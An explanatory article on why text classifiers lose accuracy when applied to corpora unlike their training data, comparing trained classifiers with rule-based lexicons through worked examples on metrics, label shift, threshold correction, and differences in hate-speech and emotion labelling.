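# Why text classifiers lose accuracy outside their training corpus, and how rule-based systems compare

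## Trained classifiers, rule-based systems and the corpora they are tested on

Text classification means giving each text one label from a fixed list. The list may be as short as "spam" and "not spam" or include every language a web page could be in. In sentiment analysis, a much-studied version, the labels are "positive", "negative" and sometimes "neutral", and the texts are reviews, posts or editorials. The two broad approaches are to write the rules by hand or to have a program work out from labelled texts which words go with which label.

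Suppose a company has a trained classifier that learned from several thousand film reviews and labels new film reviews correctly about nine times in ten. The company now runs it on hotel reviews. The program and the label names are the same, but hotel guests write about mattresses, street noise and breakfast, which film reviewers had little reason to mention, and hardly ever write about acting. The program will still label every hotel review, but it will usually get more of them wrong. How many more, and whether hand-written rules would have lost less accuracy, depends on how people made each program and how the two sets of reviews differ.

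### How a trained classifier is built

Building a supervised classifier starts with a training set, a pile of texts that each carry the correct label. The program then turns every text into features, which are simply numbers computed from it, such as how often "awful" occurs. Each feature has a weight, positive if the feature counts towards a label and negative if it counts against. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in wide use, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

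z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their standard textbook, work this through for a short film review that calls the writing second-rate and the cast great. They use six features, with weights shown here in parentheses. The review has three words from a list of positive words (2.5), two from a list of negative words (−5.0), one "no" (−1.2), three pronouns such as "I" and "you" (0.5), no exclamation mark (2.0), and a length whose logarithm is 4.19 (0.7). The weighted features plus b = 0.1 sum to 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70. This is above 0.5, so the label is "positive".

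Jurafsky and Martin made up those weights for the example. In a real classifier, a learning program sets them. It computes probabilities for the training texts, measures how far they are from the correct labels, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each weight therefore reflects what appeared with a label in those particular texts, whether or not the connection would make sense to a reader.

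A trained classifier has no weight for a word that never occurred in its training corpus. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, show this with naive Bayes, an older method that gets its weights by counting how often each word occurs under each label. They train it on five one-line film reviews and then test it on "predictable with no fun". None of the five contains "with", so the method ignores that word and uses the other three, rating "negative" nearly twice as probable as "positive". Ignoring "with" does little harm, but ignoring "mattress" or "bedbugs" in a hotel review could remove evidence the classifier needs.

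### Rule-based systems, and what "unsupervised" means

In a rule-based system, people write the word list and the instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example, a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "love" and the word before is not "don't". Working systems have word lists with thousands of entries, usually each with a score, and instructions for things like negation and emphasis. A word list with labels or scores is called a lexicon.

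Researchers often call rule-based systems unsupervised, which is correct in the narrow sense that nobody fitted them to labelled texts for the task. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) say that VADER, a widely used sentiment program for social media, needs no training data. But to build it they collected more than 90,000 human ratings, ten for each of over 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and abbreviations. They drew its rules from 800 tweets that two experts had examined one by one, and they set the amount an exclamation mark adds to a score using an experiment in which 30 people rated tweets. VADER therefore depends on a great deal of human judgement, some of it about whole texts, so the distinction between "written" and "fitted" systems is less clear than the names suggest.

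Rule writers also look at texts while they work, and comparisons with trained classifiers should take those texts into account. Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, scored by hand all the adjectives in a development corpus of 400 reviews, from −5 for extremely negative to +5 for extremely positive. The corpus had 50 reviews on each of eight subjects, including films and hotels. Their system therefore has an advantage on hotel reviews over the film-review classifier above, because its makers had already taken adjectives from some hotel reviews.

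Rule-based systems and trained classifiers use much the same arithmetic. Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *Modular Domain Adaptation* that people mostly use a lexicon by adding up the listed words in a text, which makes it a linear model like logistic regression. The weights come from different sources, however. "Great" has a high score in VADER because ten people rated it strongly positive without seeing it in a text. In a trained classifier, it has a high weight because it appeared often in the favourable training reviews.

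Neither rule-based systems nor trained classifiers are better in general. Rules can break when circumstances change, and for many tasks people find it hard to foresee how words will interact. However, Jurafsky and Martin advise that when the training texts are few or unlike the test texts, a trained classifier may generalise better with two features, the counts of positive and negative lexicon words, than with a separate weight for every word. They expect separate weights to work better when there are plenty of training texts that match the test texts.

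### Word counts, encoders and prompted language models

A word-count classifier has one feature for each word or short run of words in its vocabulary, and it ignores word order except within those runs. Common types are logistic regression, naive Bayes and the support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates the labels. These classifiers learn only from their labelled training texts.

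A fine-tuned encoder begins as a language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers that reflect word order and context, and further training on labelled examples then adjusts the whole model to the task. Chen and colleagues write both word-count classifiers and encoders as p = softmax(b + f(x)ᵀW), where softmax is the several-label version of the squeezing step above and W holds the weights. The term f(x) is the list of words present in the text for a word-count classifier, and the language model's list of numbers for an encoder. An encoder can therefore make use of a word that is missing from the labelled texts, provided the word was common enough in the unlabelled ones.

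A zero-shot language model classifies text using a written instruction and the names of the labels, without labelled examples. General-purpose chat models can do this, as can "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of free text. Several providers released models in this format in September and October 2026. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) compares both types with fine-tuned encoders. Like a rule-based system, a zero-shot model needs no labelled texts for the task, but nobody can inspect the rule it uses to choose a label.

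### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

To score any of these systems, researchers compare its labels with human ones and count. Jurafsky and Martin use an invented program that sorts 367 e-mails into three classes:

| | People: urgent | People: normal | People: spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: urgent | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Program: normal | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| Program: spam | 3 | 30 | 200 |

The program's label matches the human label for the 8 + 60 + 200 = 268 e-mails on the diagonal. Accuracy is the share of texts that the program labels correctly, here 268 / 367, or 73%.

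Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time. The program labelled 19 e-mails urgent and was right about 8, so its precision for "urgent" is 8 / 19 = 0.42. People had marked 16 e-mails as urgent, and the program found 8 of them, so its recall is 8 / 16 = 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.46 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a program can't get a high F1 here by labelling all 367 e-mails urgent. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 16 / 367 = 0.04 and its F1 only 0.08.

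The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.56 for "normal" and 0.83 for "spam". Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, is 0.61. This is well below the accuracy because two thirds of these e-mails are spam, which the program classifies well. Accuracy therefore hides how poorly it does on the urgent ones. In a more extreme example from Jurafsky and Martin, 100 of a million tweets are about a certain brand of pie. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

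Comparisons across corpora often use macro-F1 because class sizes are far more uneven in some corpora than in others. Researchers usually give differences in points, where one point is 0.01 of macro-F1 or one percentage point of accuracy.

### What a random split tests

A classifier can do very well on its training texts by memorising them, so developers hold some texts back. They generally shuffle the corpus, train on the largest part, use a second part (the development set) to choose between versions, and score the chosen version on a third part (the test set). With a small corpus, they may use cross-validation instead. They split the corpus into, say, ten pieces, train ten classifiers, each with a different piece left out, and average the classifiers' scores on the pieces left out.

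These procedures catch memorising, but not a classifier's dependence on peculiarities of the whole corpus, because shuffling spreads such peculiarities evenly over the training and test texts. For example, reviews of the same film mention the same actors. If most reviewers liked the film, an actor's name will predict "positive" in both the training and test sets, but it won't help classify hotel reviews. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes a more direct leak, in which researchers shuffle single sentences and so put sentences from one document in both sets.

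In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) measured how much this inflates a system's scores. For seven language tasks, they compared scores from random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources, on which users would expect the system to work. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks. When sorting headlines into five kinds of news, the classifier made 68% fewer errors than random guessing under random splits, and 62% fewer on headlines from the latest year of the same collection. When detecting whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence, the reduction fell from 81% to 45% on sentences from a different collection of books.

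They also tried to build harder tests from the original corpora, for instance by choosing test texts as unlike the training texts as possible. In four of the seven tasks, even those texts gave higher scores than the new samples did. This seems to me the more damaging result for anyone hoping to rely on a single corpus.

They also tried to make harder tests from the original corpora, for instance by choosing test texts as unlike the training texts as possible. In four of the seven tasks, even these tests gave higher performance estimates than the new samples did, which suggests that a single corpus is not enough to estimate how well a classifier will perform on new text.

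Those systems are from 2020 or before, but the gap between kinds of split remains. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making deliberately dissimilar splits, tests two neural models on 400,000 documents, one using the text of each page and the other only its image. Two of the library's methods cut the models' balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) by 11.9 to 24.3 points. Dissimilar splits are not always harder, however. One method that made some of the hardest tests for text classification lowered F1 by only 1.0 point when the task was to find names in news text. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no split is right for every purpose. A random split is a reasonable test for someone who will only label more texts of the same kind from the same source, but the company with the hotel reviews needs a different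 one.

### Corpora and domains

A corpus here is a collection of texts from one source, labelled under one set of instructions. "Domain" more loosely means the kind of text a corpus holds. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, found no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers used it to mean vocabulary, others style, genre and medium. She suggests treating a domain as a region with fuzzy edges in a space of many dimensions, including topic, genre, dialect and the writer's age, and a corpus as a sample from that space. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) still calls the concept under-defined, and works with genre and topic as two of its largest dimensions.

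Plank (2016) trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on, on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. It was right for 98% of words in other articles from the paper, 92% in one collection of tweets, and 67% in another. Both collections could be called "the Twitter domain", so giving two corpora the same label doesn't guarantee that a tagger will be similarly accurate on both. This is still true, although taggers have improved since 2016.

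Many researchers treat each corpus as a domain of its own. Piccolo and colleagues do so with ten social-media datasets, and call an encoder in-domain only if its training texts come from the dataset on which they test it, so that the source and labelling instructions are the same. This definition is clear and easy to apply, but the subject, style and labelling instructions can all change together from one corpus to another. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) concentrates on changes of topic, such as from book reviews to reviews of kitchen products, to keep differences in annotation guidelines out of the measurement. The move from films to hotels might change the topic but not the labelling scheme, if all the reviews come from one website where every reviewer gives stars on the same scale. It might change both, if the reviews come from two research projects with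 separate instructions for what counts as "negative".

A classifier's in-domain score is its score on held-out texts from its training corpus. Its cross-corpus score is its score on a corpus that supplied no training texts. In that case, the training corpus is the source and the other corpus is the target. The loss is the gap between an in-domain score and a cross-corpus score. It is called the source drop if the in-domain score comes from the source corpus, and the target drop if it comes from a classifier trained on the target. A rule-based system has no training corpus and therefore no in-domain score, but its scores can also differ widely between corpora because some corpora are harder than others for any system.

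## What can differ between two corpora: texts, label frequencies and label definitions

Statistically, a labelled corpus is a sample of pairs, each made up of a text x and a label y. P(x,y) is the probability of drawing a particular pair, and it factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often a text like x turns up, P(y) is the share of texts with label y, P(y|x) is the probability that text x has label y, and P(x|y) is how often a text like x turns up among texts with label y. Film and hotel reviews differ in P(x) because they use different words. They differ in P(y) if half the film reviews are negative but only a tenth of the hotel reviews are. They also differ in P(y|x) if the film annotators labelled "fine for what it is" negative and the hotel annotators labelled it positive. Researchers call it covariate shift when P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same,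 label shift when P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same, and concept shift when P(y|x) changes.

In real corpora these changes are hard to tell apart, because a change in label frequencies also alters P(y|x), even if all the labellers follow the same instructions. Suppose 10% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones contain the phrase "nothing special". When half the reviews are negative, a review with that phrase is negative with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.025), or 67%. When only a tenth are negative, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.045), or 18%. The more likely label for a review with that phrase changes from negative to positive, even though the definition of "negative" is the same. A researcher therefore has to account for label frequencies before attributing a change in P(y|x) to different definitions.

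### An upper limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a trained classifier can do on a target corpus. For a task with two labels:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of source texts that the classifier gets wrong. The other two terms depend on H, the set of all classifiers of the same type. For a logistic regression with a fixed vocabulary, H contains the classifiers produced by every possible setting of the weights.

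The divergence d measures how much the source and target texts differ, using pairs of classifiers in H. The two classifiers in a pair give different labels to some fraction of the source texts and some fraction of the target texts. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs in H, is ½d. Computing d doesn't require labelled texts.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. It is large when no classifier in H has low error on both corpora. For example, if both corpora held the same texts but their labellers gave opposite labels to 20% of them, every classifier would be wrong about each of those texts in one of the corpora, so λ would be at least 0.20.

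To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h* the compromise classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

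This is an upper limit because d comes from the worst pair in H. If the actual h and h* disagree at similar rates on both corpora, the target error can be far below the limit. With an invented source error of 0.10, ½d of 0.30 and λ of 0.15, the limit is 0.55, which is worse than tossing a coin, but the true target error might be 0.12.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with 1,600 words and word pairs as features. They estimated the divergence between two products by training a classifier to tell their reviews apart; the more easily it can do this, the greater the divergence. With clothing as the target, more distant sources gave higher error. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, and they warn against reading their curves as forecasts of the true error. The full theorem also has a term for the uncertainty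 of estimating the divergence from a sample. With their 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product, that term is about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1.

λ has a different problem, which is that nobody can compute it without labelled target texts. For product reviews Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible. They expect that one classifier with positive weights for all words of praise and negative weights for all words of complaint would do well on every product. That is plausible when all the labels come from customers' star ratings on one website. It is much less so for labels such as "hate speech".

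The bound takes an odd form for a rule-based system that nobody adjusts. H then contains only one classifier, which cannot disagree with itself, so d is zero however different the texts are. But λ becomes the system's own source error plus its own target error, and the bound reduces to

target error ≤ 2 × source error + target error

This is true of any program and does not limit the error on the target corpus. If the rules are fixed, training cannot have tuned their weights to the source corpus. They may still not suit the target corpus, and the only way to find out is to test them on it.

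### When only the label frequencies change

F1 can collapse between two corpora even if a program handles each kind of text exactly as well in both. Suppose a program has a recall, or sensitivity, of 90%, and a specificity of 90%, which means that it leaves 90% of the negative texts alone. These are its results on two corpora of 1,000 texts:

| | 500 positive texts | 50 positive texts |
|---|---|---|
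| Positive texts found | 450 | 45 |
| Positive texts missed | 50 | 5 |
| Negative texts wrongly labelled positive | 50 | 95 |
| Negative texts correctly labelled | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| F1 for the positive class | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The second corpus has so many negative texts that the 10% the program wrongly labels positive outnumber the positive texts it correctly finds. Precision falls to a third and F1 also falls, but accuracy stays the same.

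This calculation doesn't depend on how the program was made, so a word list with the same sensitivity and specificity loses the same 43 points of F1. When a trained classifier and a rule-based system both do worse on a corpus with few positive texts, some of the drop may therefore be unrelated to training.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing corpora because it doesn't depend on the share of positive texts or on the threshold above which the classifier labels a text positive. However, it doesn't show whether that threshold is badly placed, which can cause many errors in practice.

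### Moving the threshold

If the label frequencies are all that has changed, the remedy is simple. In a logistic regression, only the constant b needs to change:

new b = b + ln(t / (1 − t)) − ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the share of positive texts in the source and t the share in the target. Going from 50% to 5% lowers b by 2.94. A text that had a probability of 0.90 now has one of 0.32. Leaving b alone and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 has the same effect on the labels. That threshold gives the best accuracy. People who care more about F1 usually try out many thresholds on some labelled target texts and keep the best. A rule-based system that returns a score, as VADER does, also has a cut-off to move, but its scores are not probabilities, so the formula doesn't apply and its users have to find the cut-off by trial.

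The correction requires at least a rough estimate of t. Chen and colleagues built the label frequencies of each training corpus into b, so that users could later enter the frequencies of their own corpus. They tested this on groups of related corpora, holding out one corpus at a time. On five sentiment corpora, the average accuracy of logistic regression rose from 64.7% to 69.0% when they estimated the frequencies from 250 labelled texts, and to 69.5% with the exact frequencies. The average for a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder rose from 78.9% to 81.9% with either the estimated or the exact frequencies. On news articles with fifteen possible labels, accuracy rose by only one or two points.

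More recent results are similar, with some failures. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained RoBERTa encoders on three emotion corpora: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). All three have the labels anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, which gives 30 combinations of label, source corpus and target corpus. They measured error with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). On average, the transferred classifiers scored 0.112 worse than classifiers trained on the target corpus. Shifting b by the difference in label frequencies reduced this gap to 0.055, and fitting b to labelled target texts reduced it to 0.031.

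A standard method that estimates the label frequencies in the target corpus from unlabelled texts widened the gap slightly, to 0.122. The method assumes that positive texts are alike in both corpora, that negative texts are too, and that only their proportions differ. Its failure suggests that more than the proportions had changed.

With their original thresholds, the XED classifiers had an average F1 of only 0.023 on BRIGHTER. New thresholds raised this to 0.562, compared with 0.702 for classifiers trained on BRIGHTER, so the original thresholds accounted for most of the gap. But when Öhman and Koufakou tested the XED classifiers on GoEmotions, F1 was only 0.17 even with new thresholds, compared with 0.569 for classifiers trained on GoEmotions.

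Thresholds can also keep a classifier from labelling difficult texts. Raaijmakers and Kraaij (2010), in *Classifier Calibration for Multi-Domain Sentiment Classification*, set two thresholds using 100 labelled reviews from the source corpus and 100 from the target. Reviews that scored between the thresholds went to a person. Half the reviews in each corpus were positive, so differences in label frequency did not affect accuracy. A support vector machine trained on reviews of kitchen products correctly labelled 76.3% of book reviews. With thresholds chosen for high accuracy, it was correct on 84.0% of the reviews it labelled, but it left 52.8% of them for a person to label.

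Moving a threshold does not change the order in which a classifier ranks the texts, so it cannot correct a ranking that differs from the one the target corpus's labellers would have given.

### What counts as hate speech

Researchers have studied differences in label definition most often for hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) traces these differences to the legal, cultural and institutional settings in which people write the definitions, which then enter the corpora through labelling guidelines. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) lists the definitions behind corpora in many languages. The definition for a Spanish corpus covers speech that denigrates people for belonging to a group, including groups based on political affiliation. The definition for an English corpus covers speech that dehumanises people, typically from minorities, and that may incite hate crimes. A post that calls the governing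 party's voters vermin fits the Spanish definition well and the English one badly. A list of hateful words has the same problem, because its makers also have to decide which groups it should cover.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize…?*, made the largest of the earlier comparisons, with nine English corpora and 1,698 classifiers. Classifiers trained on the labels "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech", probably because much abuse consists of the same few dozen insults wherever it appears. Whether a text is hate speech depends more on who the target is, and the definitions differ on which targets count.

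Researchers who test a classifier across such corpora must first convert the labels to one scheme, which involves further choices. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, reduced three English corpora to "hate" and "not hate". HatEval, a corpus of tweets that covers hatred of women and immigrants, already had these two labels. For the Davidson corpus, which has "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither", they counted a tweet as hate if most of its labellers had chosen "hate speech", or if most had chosen "offensive" and at least one had chosen "hate speech". Tweets of the second kind make up 70% of the Davidson tweets counted as hate. From HateXplain, they dropped every post that at least two of its three labellers had called offensive. A text with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate speech" therefore counts as hate in the Davidson corpus but is excluded from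 HateXplain.

Shubeli and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on each corpus and tested it on the other two. The average AUC was 0.672, which is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. The average rose to 0.914 once BERT had also trained on 2,000 human-labelled target texts and many more labelled by a language model, so the target corpora were not too difficult for BERT.

Most of BERT's loss probably comes from words and cues that it learned from a single corpus, rather than from differences between the definitions. When Shubeli and colleagues prompted Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, with ten generally worded questions about hate speech, it averaged 0.874 on the three corpora. If the three definitions were far apart, one general idea of hate speech could hardly rank the texts so well in all of them. This argument is weakened by the fact that they had dropped most of the texts that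 were offensive but arguably not hateful, and with them many of the cases on which definitions differ. The gap between definitions could be wider in the full corpora.

The results in *PersonaHate* (2026) also suggest that most definitions share a core of clear cases. The best encoders trained on its synthetic posts had an F1 above 70% on three of four test corpora, even though one of the four grades posts by severity and the others separate hateful from offensive language. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) uses sixteen corpora and merges "offensive" into "hate" where a corpus has both. It warns that such merging can inflate recall on corpora with a broad positive class. Ordinary insults that a classifier flags may then count as correctly detected hate speech.

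### Emotion labels

Bostan and Klinger (2018), in *An Analysis of Annotated Corpora for Emotion Classification in Text*, made the first systematic comparison of emotion corpora. They mapped the labels of twelve corpora, whose texts included tweets, blogs, headlines, dialogues and fairy tales, to a common list. They then trained a word-count classifier on each corpus and tested it on all the others. F1 averaged 63% on held-out texts from the training corpus and 24% across the 132 pairs of different corpora. The gap was widest for Emotion-Stimulus, a corpus made for studying what causes emotions. A classifier trained on it scored 98% on held-out texts from the same corpus and an average of 15% on the other eleven.

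All three kinds of change contribute to that fall of 39 points. The texts differ, but similarity of vocabulary correlated only weakly (0.32) with how well a classifier transferred. The label frequencies also differ. Counting only the six basic emotions, joy makes up 74% of the labels in the dialogue corpus but 12% in a corpus of tweets about elections, where disgust makes up 56%.

The list of labels also varies. One corpus has only "happy" and "sad", and Bostan and Klinger used only the labels that the source and target had in common. This probably explains why a classifier trained on that corpus did better on news headlines (63%) than on its own tweets (51%). Some of the 132 scores are for much easier tasks than others, so the average of 24% is only a rough guide.

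Those were word-count classifiers. In *Towards a new Benchmark for Emotion Detection in NLP*, Koufakou, Nieves and Peller (2024) fine-tuned a small RoBERTa-type encoder on eleven newer corpora and, in a few cases, tested it on a corpus it was not trained on. After training on tweets, the encoder had an F1 in the mid-30s on comments from two websites for programmers, compared with 44% after training on comments from the same site. F1 was around ten points lower even though all three corpora use the same six label names. But the encoder trained on GoEmotions scored 38% on a corpus of essays, seven points more than one trained on the essays. The essay corpus has only 2,600 texts, and training on a large corpus can give better results than training on a small one, even if the large one contains a different kind of text.

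To separate the causes further, Öhman and Koufakou trained a single encoder with a separate output for each of their three corpora and compared the outputs on identical texts. On 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output labelled 71% as fearful and the GoEmotions output 8%. Yet the two outputs ranked the texts in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For fear, then, the two corpora differ mainly in how much fear a text must express to get the label, and a new threshold corrects most of that difference.

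For surprise, even the ranking of texts differs between the two outputs. One BRIGHTER text, which describes a black eye and a sore head but ends happily with a win, is near the 77th percentile for surprise on the XED output and near the 5th on the BRIGHTER output. Where the two outputs disagreed sharply, the human labels mostly matched the BRIGHTER output. The BRIGHTER labellers had marked surprise in 66 of the 103 texts that were in the top quarter for surprise on the BRIGHTER output and the bottom quarter on the XED output. They had marked it in one of the 28 texts where these positions were reversed.

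Such differences can reverse a finding. Öhman and Koufakou ran the BRIGHTER and XED classifiers on two collections of tweets not used in training, one from 2016 and one from 2017. The BRIGHTER classifier detected more surprise in the 2016 tweets, while the XED classifier detected more in the 2017 tweets, a conflict that a social scientist using only one of them would not have seen.

### Labellers who disagree

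Disagreement among the people who labelled the target corpus can also lower a cross-corpus score. If two careful readers label the same text differently, no classifier can match both, whatever corpus it was trained on. Koufakou and colleagues found two comments by programmers that both wished someone good luck, one labelled "love" and the other "joy". Even a classifier trained on that corpus often mistook joy for love, so the same mistake by a classifier trained elsewhere doesn't show that it failed to generalise.

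A classifier trained on the target corpus can show whether inconsistent labels explain another classifier's low score there. Inconsistent labels lower both classifiers' scores, so they largely cancel out in the target drop, which compares the two on the same texts. For surprise in BRIGHTER, a classifier trained on BRIGHTER had an AUC of 0.884, so the labellers were consistent enough for a program to learn from their labels. Classifiers trained on GoEmotions and XED had AUCs of only 0.641 and 0.659 on the same texts, and labelling noise cannot explain a gap of that size.

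When labellers disagree, the rule for combining their votes can also create a difference between corpora. For one corpus of tweets, Bostan and Klinger accepted an emotion if at least one labeller had chosen it. For the fairy tales they required all the labellers to agree, which happened on only 1,280 of 15,302 sentences. Suppose three people label a text and each has an even chance of seeing anger in it. The tweet rule would label the text "anger" 87.5% of the time, and the fairy tale rule 12.5% of the time. A classifier trained on labels from one rule will therefore appear to make many errors when tested on labels from the other, even though the labellers and their opinions are the same.

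The hardest case is when the labellers of each corpus agree among themselves but the two groups follow different definitions. The same problem arises with guidelines for marking negation in medical records, and with unstated conventions that cause prompted language models to fail. A classifier may then apply the source definition perfectly to the target texts and still get a poor score. Having people label some of the target texts according to the source corpus's instructions tests this directly. If the classifier agrees with these new labels, it has generalised, and the two corpora just define the labels differently. Without such relabelling, the possible causes cannot be separated. Öhman and Koufakou acknowledge that their own comparison shows that the classifiers differ, but not whether the guidelines, the meaning of the labels or the kind of text is responsible.

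## Words that are missing from the training corpus or change their meaning

A linear word-count classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text, so anyone with the list of weights can trace a wrong label to the words that caused it. On a new corpus, a word can cause errors because it never occurred in the training texts and so has no weight, or because its weight suits the training corpus but not the new one.

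A classifier learns about a word only from training texts that contain it, so it can't learn how strong a complaint "cramped" is from reviews that never use the word. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) state formally in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* that the training texts don't determine the weight of such a word, because any value would fit them equally well. In practice the weight stays at zero, so the word adds nothing to the score.

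### An invented example: camera weights on a car review

Suppose someone trains a logistic regression on camera reviews and runs it on this review of a large family car: "Great brakes, but small boot, cramped seats and thirsty engine." The table compares the regression's weights with those of a classifier trained on reviews of large cars. All the numbers are invented, and b and the weights of the other words are zero.

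| Word | Trained on camera reviews | Trained on reviews of large cars |
|---|---|---|
| great | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| small | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| cramped | none | −1.7 |
| thirsty | none | −1.4 |
| Sum | +3.2 | −2.3 |
| P(positive) | 0.96 | 0.09 |

"Small" has a positive weight in the camera classifier because people like cameras that fit in a pocket. Buyers of large cars want space, so they use the same word as a complaint. The two sums differ by 5.5, of which 3.1 comes from the missing words, 2.3 from "small" and 0.1 from "great". Adding the two missing weights to the camera classifier would lower its probability of a positive label to 0.52, and correcting only "small" would lower it to 0.71. Either change alone would leave the label "positive", so this review needs both.

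A lexicon can fail in the same two ways, since its makers may have left out "thirsty" and can give "small" only one score.

### Four sentiment corpora

Aue and Gamon (2005), in *Customizing Sentiment Classifiers to New Domains*, measured how much accuracy classifiers of this kind lose on real texts. They trained a support vector machine on each of four corpora and tested each one on all four. The corpora were film reviews, book reviews, and customers' comments from two web surveys, one about product support and one about articles in an online knowledge base. The film reviews are long, while a survey comment may be a single phrase. Accuracy within a corpus was between 77% and 90%, but across corpora it was sometimes barely above chance.

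Their results table doesn't show whether the rows or the columns are the training corpora. Under either reading, the in-domain scores are on the diagonal and some pairs of corpora transfer very badly. Only the direction of transfer is uncertain, for example whether a low score belongs to a film classifier tested on survey comments or the reverse.

Aue and Gamon then tried several ways of reducing the loss. The simplest was to train on three corpora together and test on the fourth, which should leave fewer words without a weight. When they tested on films, accuracy was 72.89%, lower than any of the four in-domain scores.

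They also tried training only on words that occur in the target corpus. This raised accuracy on the knowledge-base comments but lowered it on another corpus, even though a weight for a word that never occurs in the target corpus can't affect any score there. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tried the same thing on product reviews, and it never helped. Their explanation is that training needs the words found only in the source corpus to get the other weights right. Suppose that many negative camera reviews contain "blurry", and that "again" often occurs in the same reviews. If "blurry" is left out, training has to fit those negative labels using the remaining words, and "again" gets a negative weight that is wrong for a car review.

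Labelled texts from the target corpus were more useful. Aue and Gamon tried 50, 100 and 200 of them, and saw gains even from these small numbers. One of their methods ignored the other three corpora. It trained naive Bayes on the few labelled target texts, used the result to estimate labels for many unlabelled target texts, retrained on both, and repeated these steps. Unlabelled texts still contain the target's vocabulary, and with 100 or 200 labels this method did better than one that used thousands of labelled texts from all the corpora but no unlabelled ones.

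### Rules learned from two corpora

To tell whether missing words or changed meanings caused a classifier's low accuracy, researchers have to compare what it learned from each corpus. Two papers from 2000 did this for word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "state" means a government or a condition. Each ambiguous word is a separate classification problem, with its senses as the labels and the surrounding words as the features.

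In *A Comparison between Supervised Learning Algorithms for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Escudero, Màrquez and Rigau tested five learning methods on 21 common nouns and verbs, with about 1,000 labelled examples and nearly ten senses each. The examples came from the *Wall Street Journal* and the Brown Corpus, which ranges from news reports to romantic fiction. The best method, a form of boosting that combines many simple rules, chose the right sense for 59.0% of the Brown examples when trained on Brown, but only 47.1% when trained on the *Journal*. Its accuracy on the *Journal* examples fell from 71.3% when trained on the *Journal* to 52.0% when trained on Brown.

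Some of this loss occurs because the frequencies of word senses differ between corpora. A program that ignores context and always chooses a word's most frequent sense in the training corpus scored 45.5% on Brown when it took those senses from Brown, but 36.4% when it took them from the *Journal*. Escudero and colleagues also found that very few of the rules boosting had learned applied to both corpora. Many of the shared rules partly contradicted each other, with the same context counting for a sense in one corpus and against it in the other.

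In *One Sense per Collocation and Genre/Topic Variations*, Martinez and Agirre counted the overlap for the same 21 words. Their rules were collocations, short combinations with neighbouring words such as "state of mind" or "state court". On average, about a third of a word's collocations appeared in the rules from both corpora, ranging from 7% for "head" to 66% for "thing".

The contradictions varied even more. For six of the words, including "car" and "cost", none of the shared collocations indicated different senses, but for "point" 86% did. Martinez and Agirre inspected some of the contradictions and found that all of them came from labellers making mistakes or applying different criteria, not from changes in meaning. "Point of view" got one sense label in 13 of its 15 Brown examples and a different one in all 19 *Journal* examples, although the phrase means much the same in a newspaper.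 An opposite weight can therefore result from inconsistent labelling, which is a different problem from a word like "small" and needs a different remedy.

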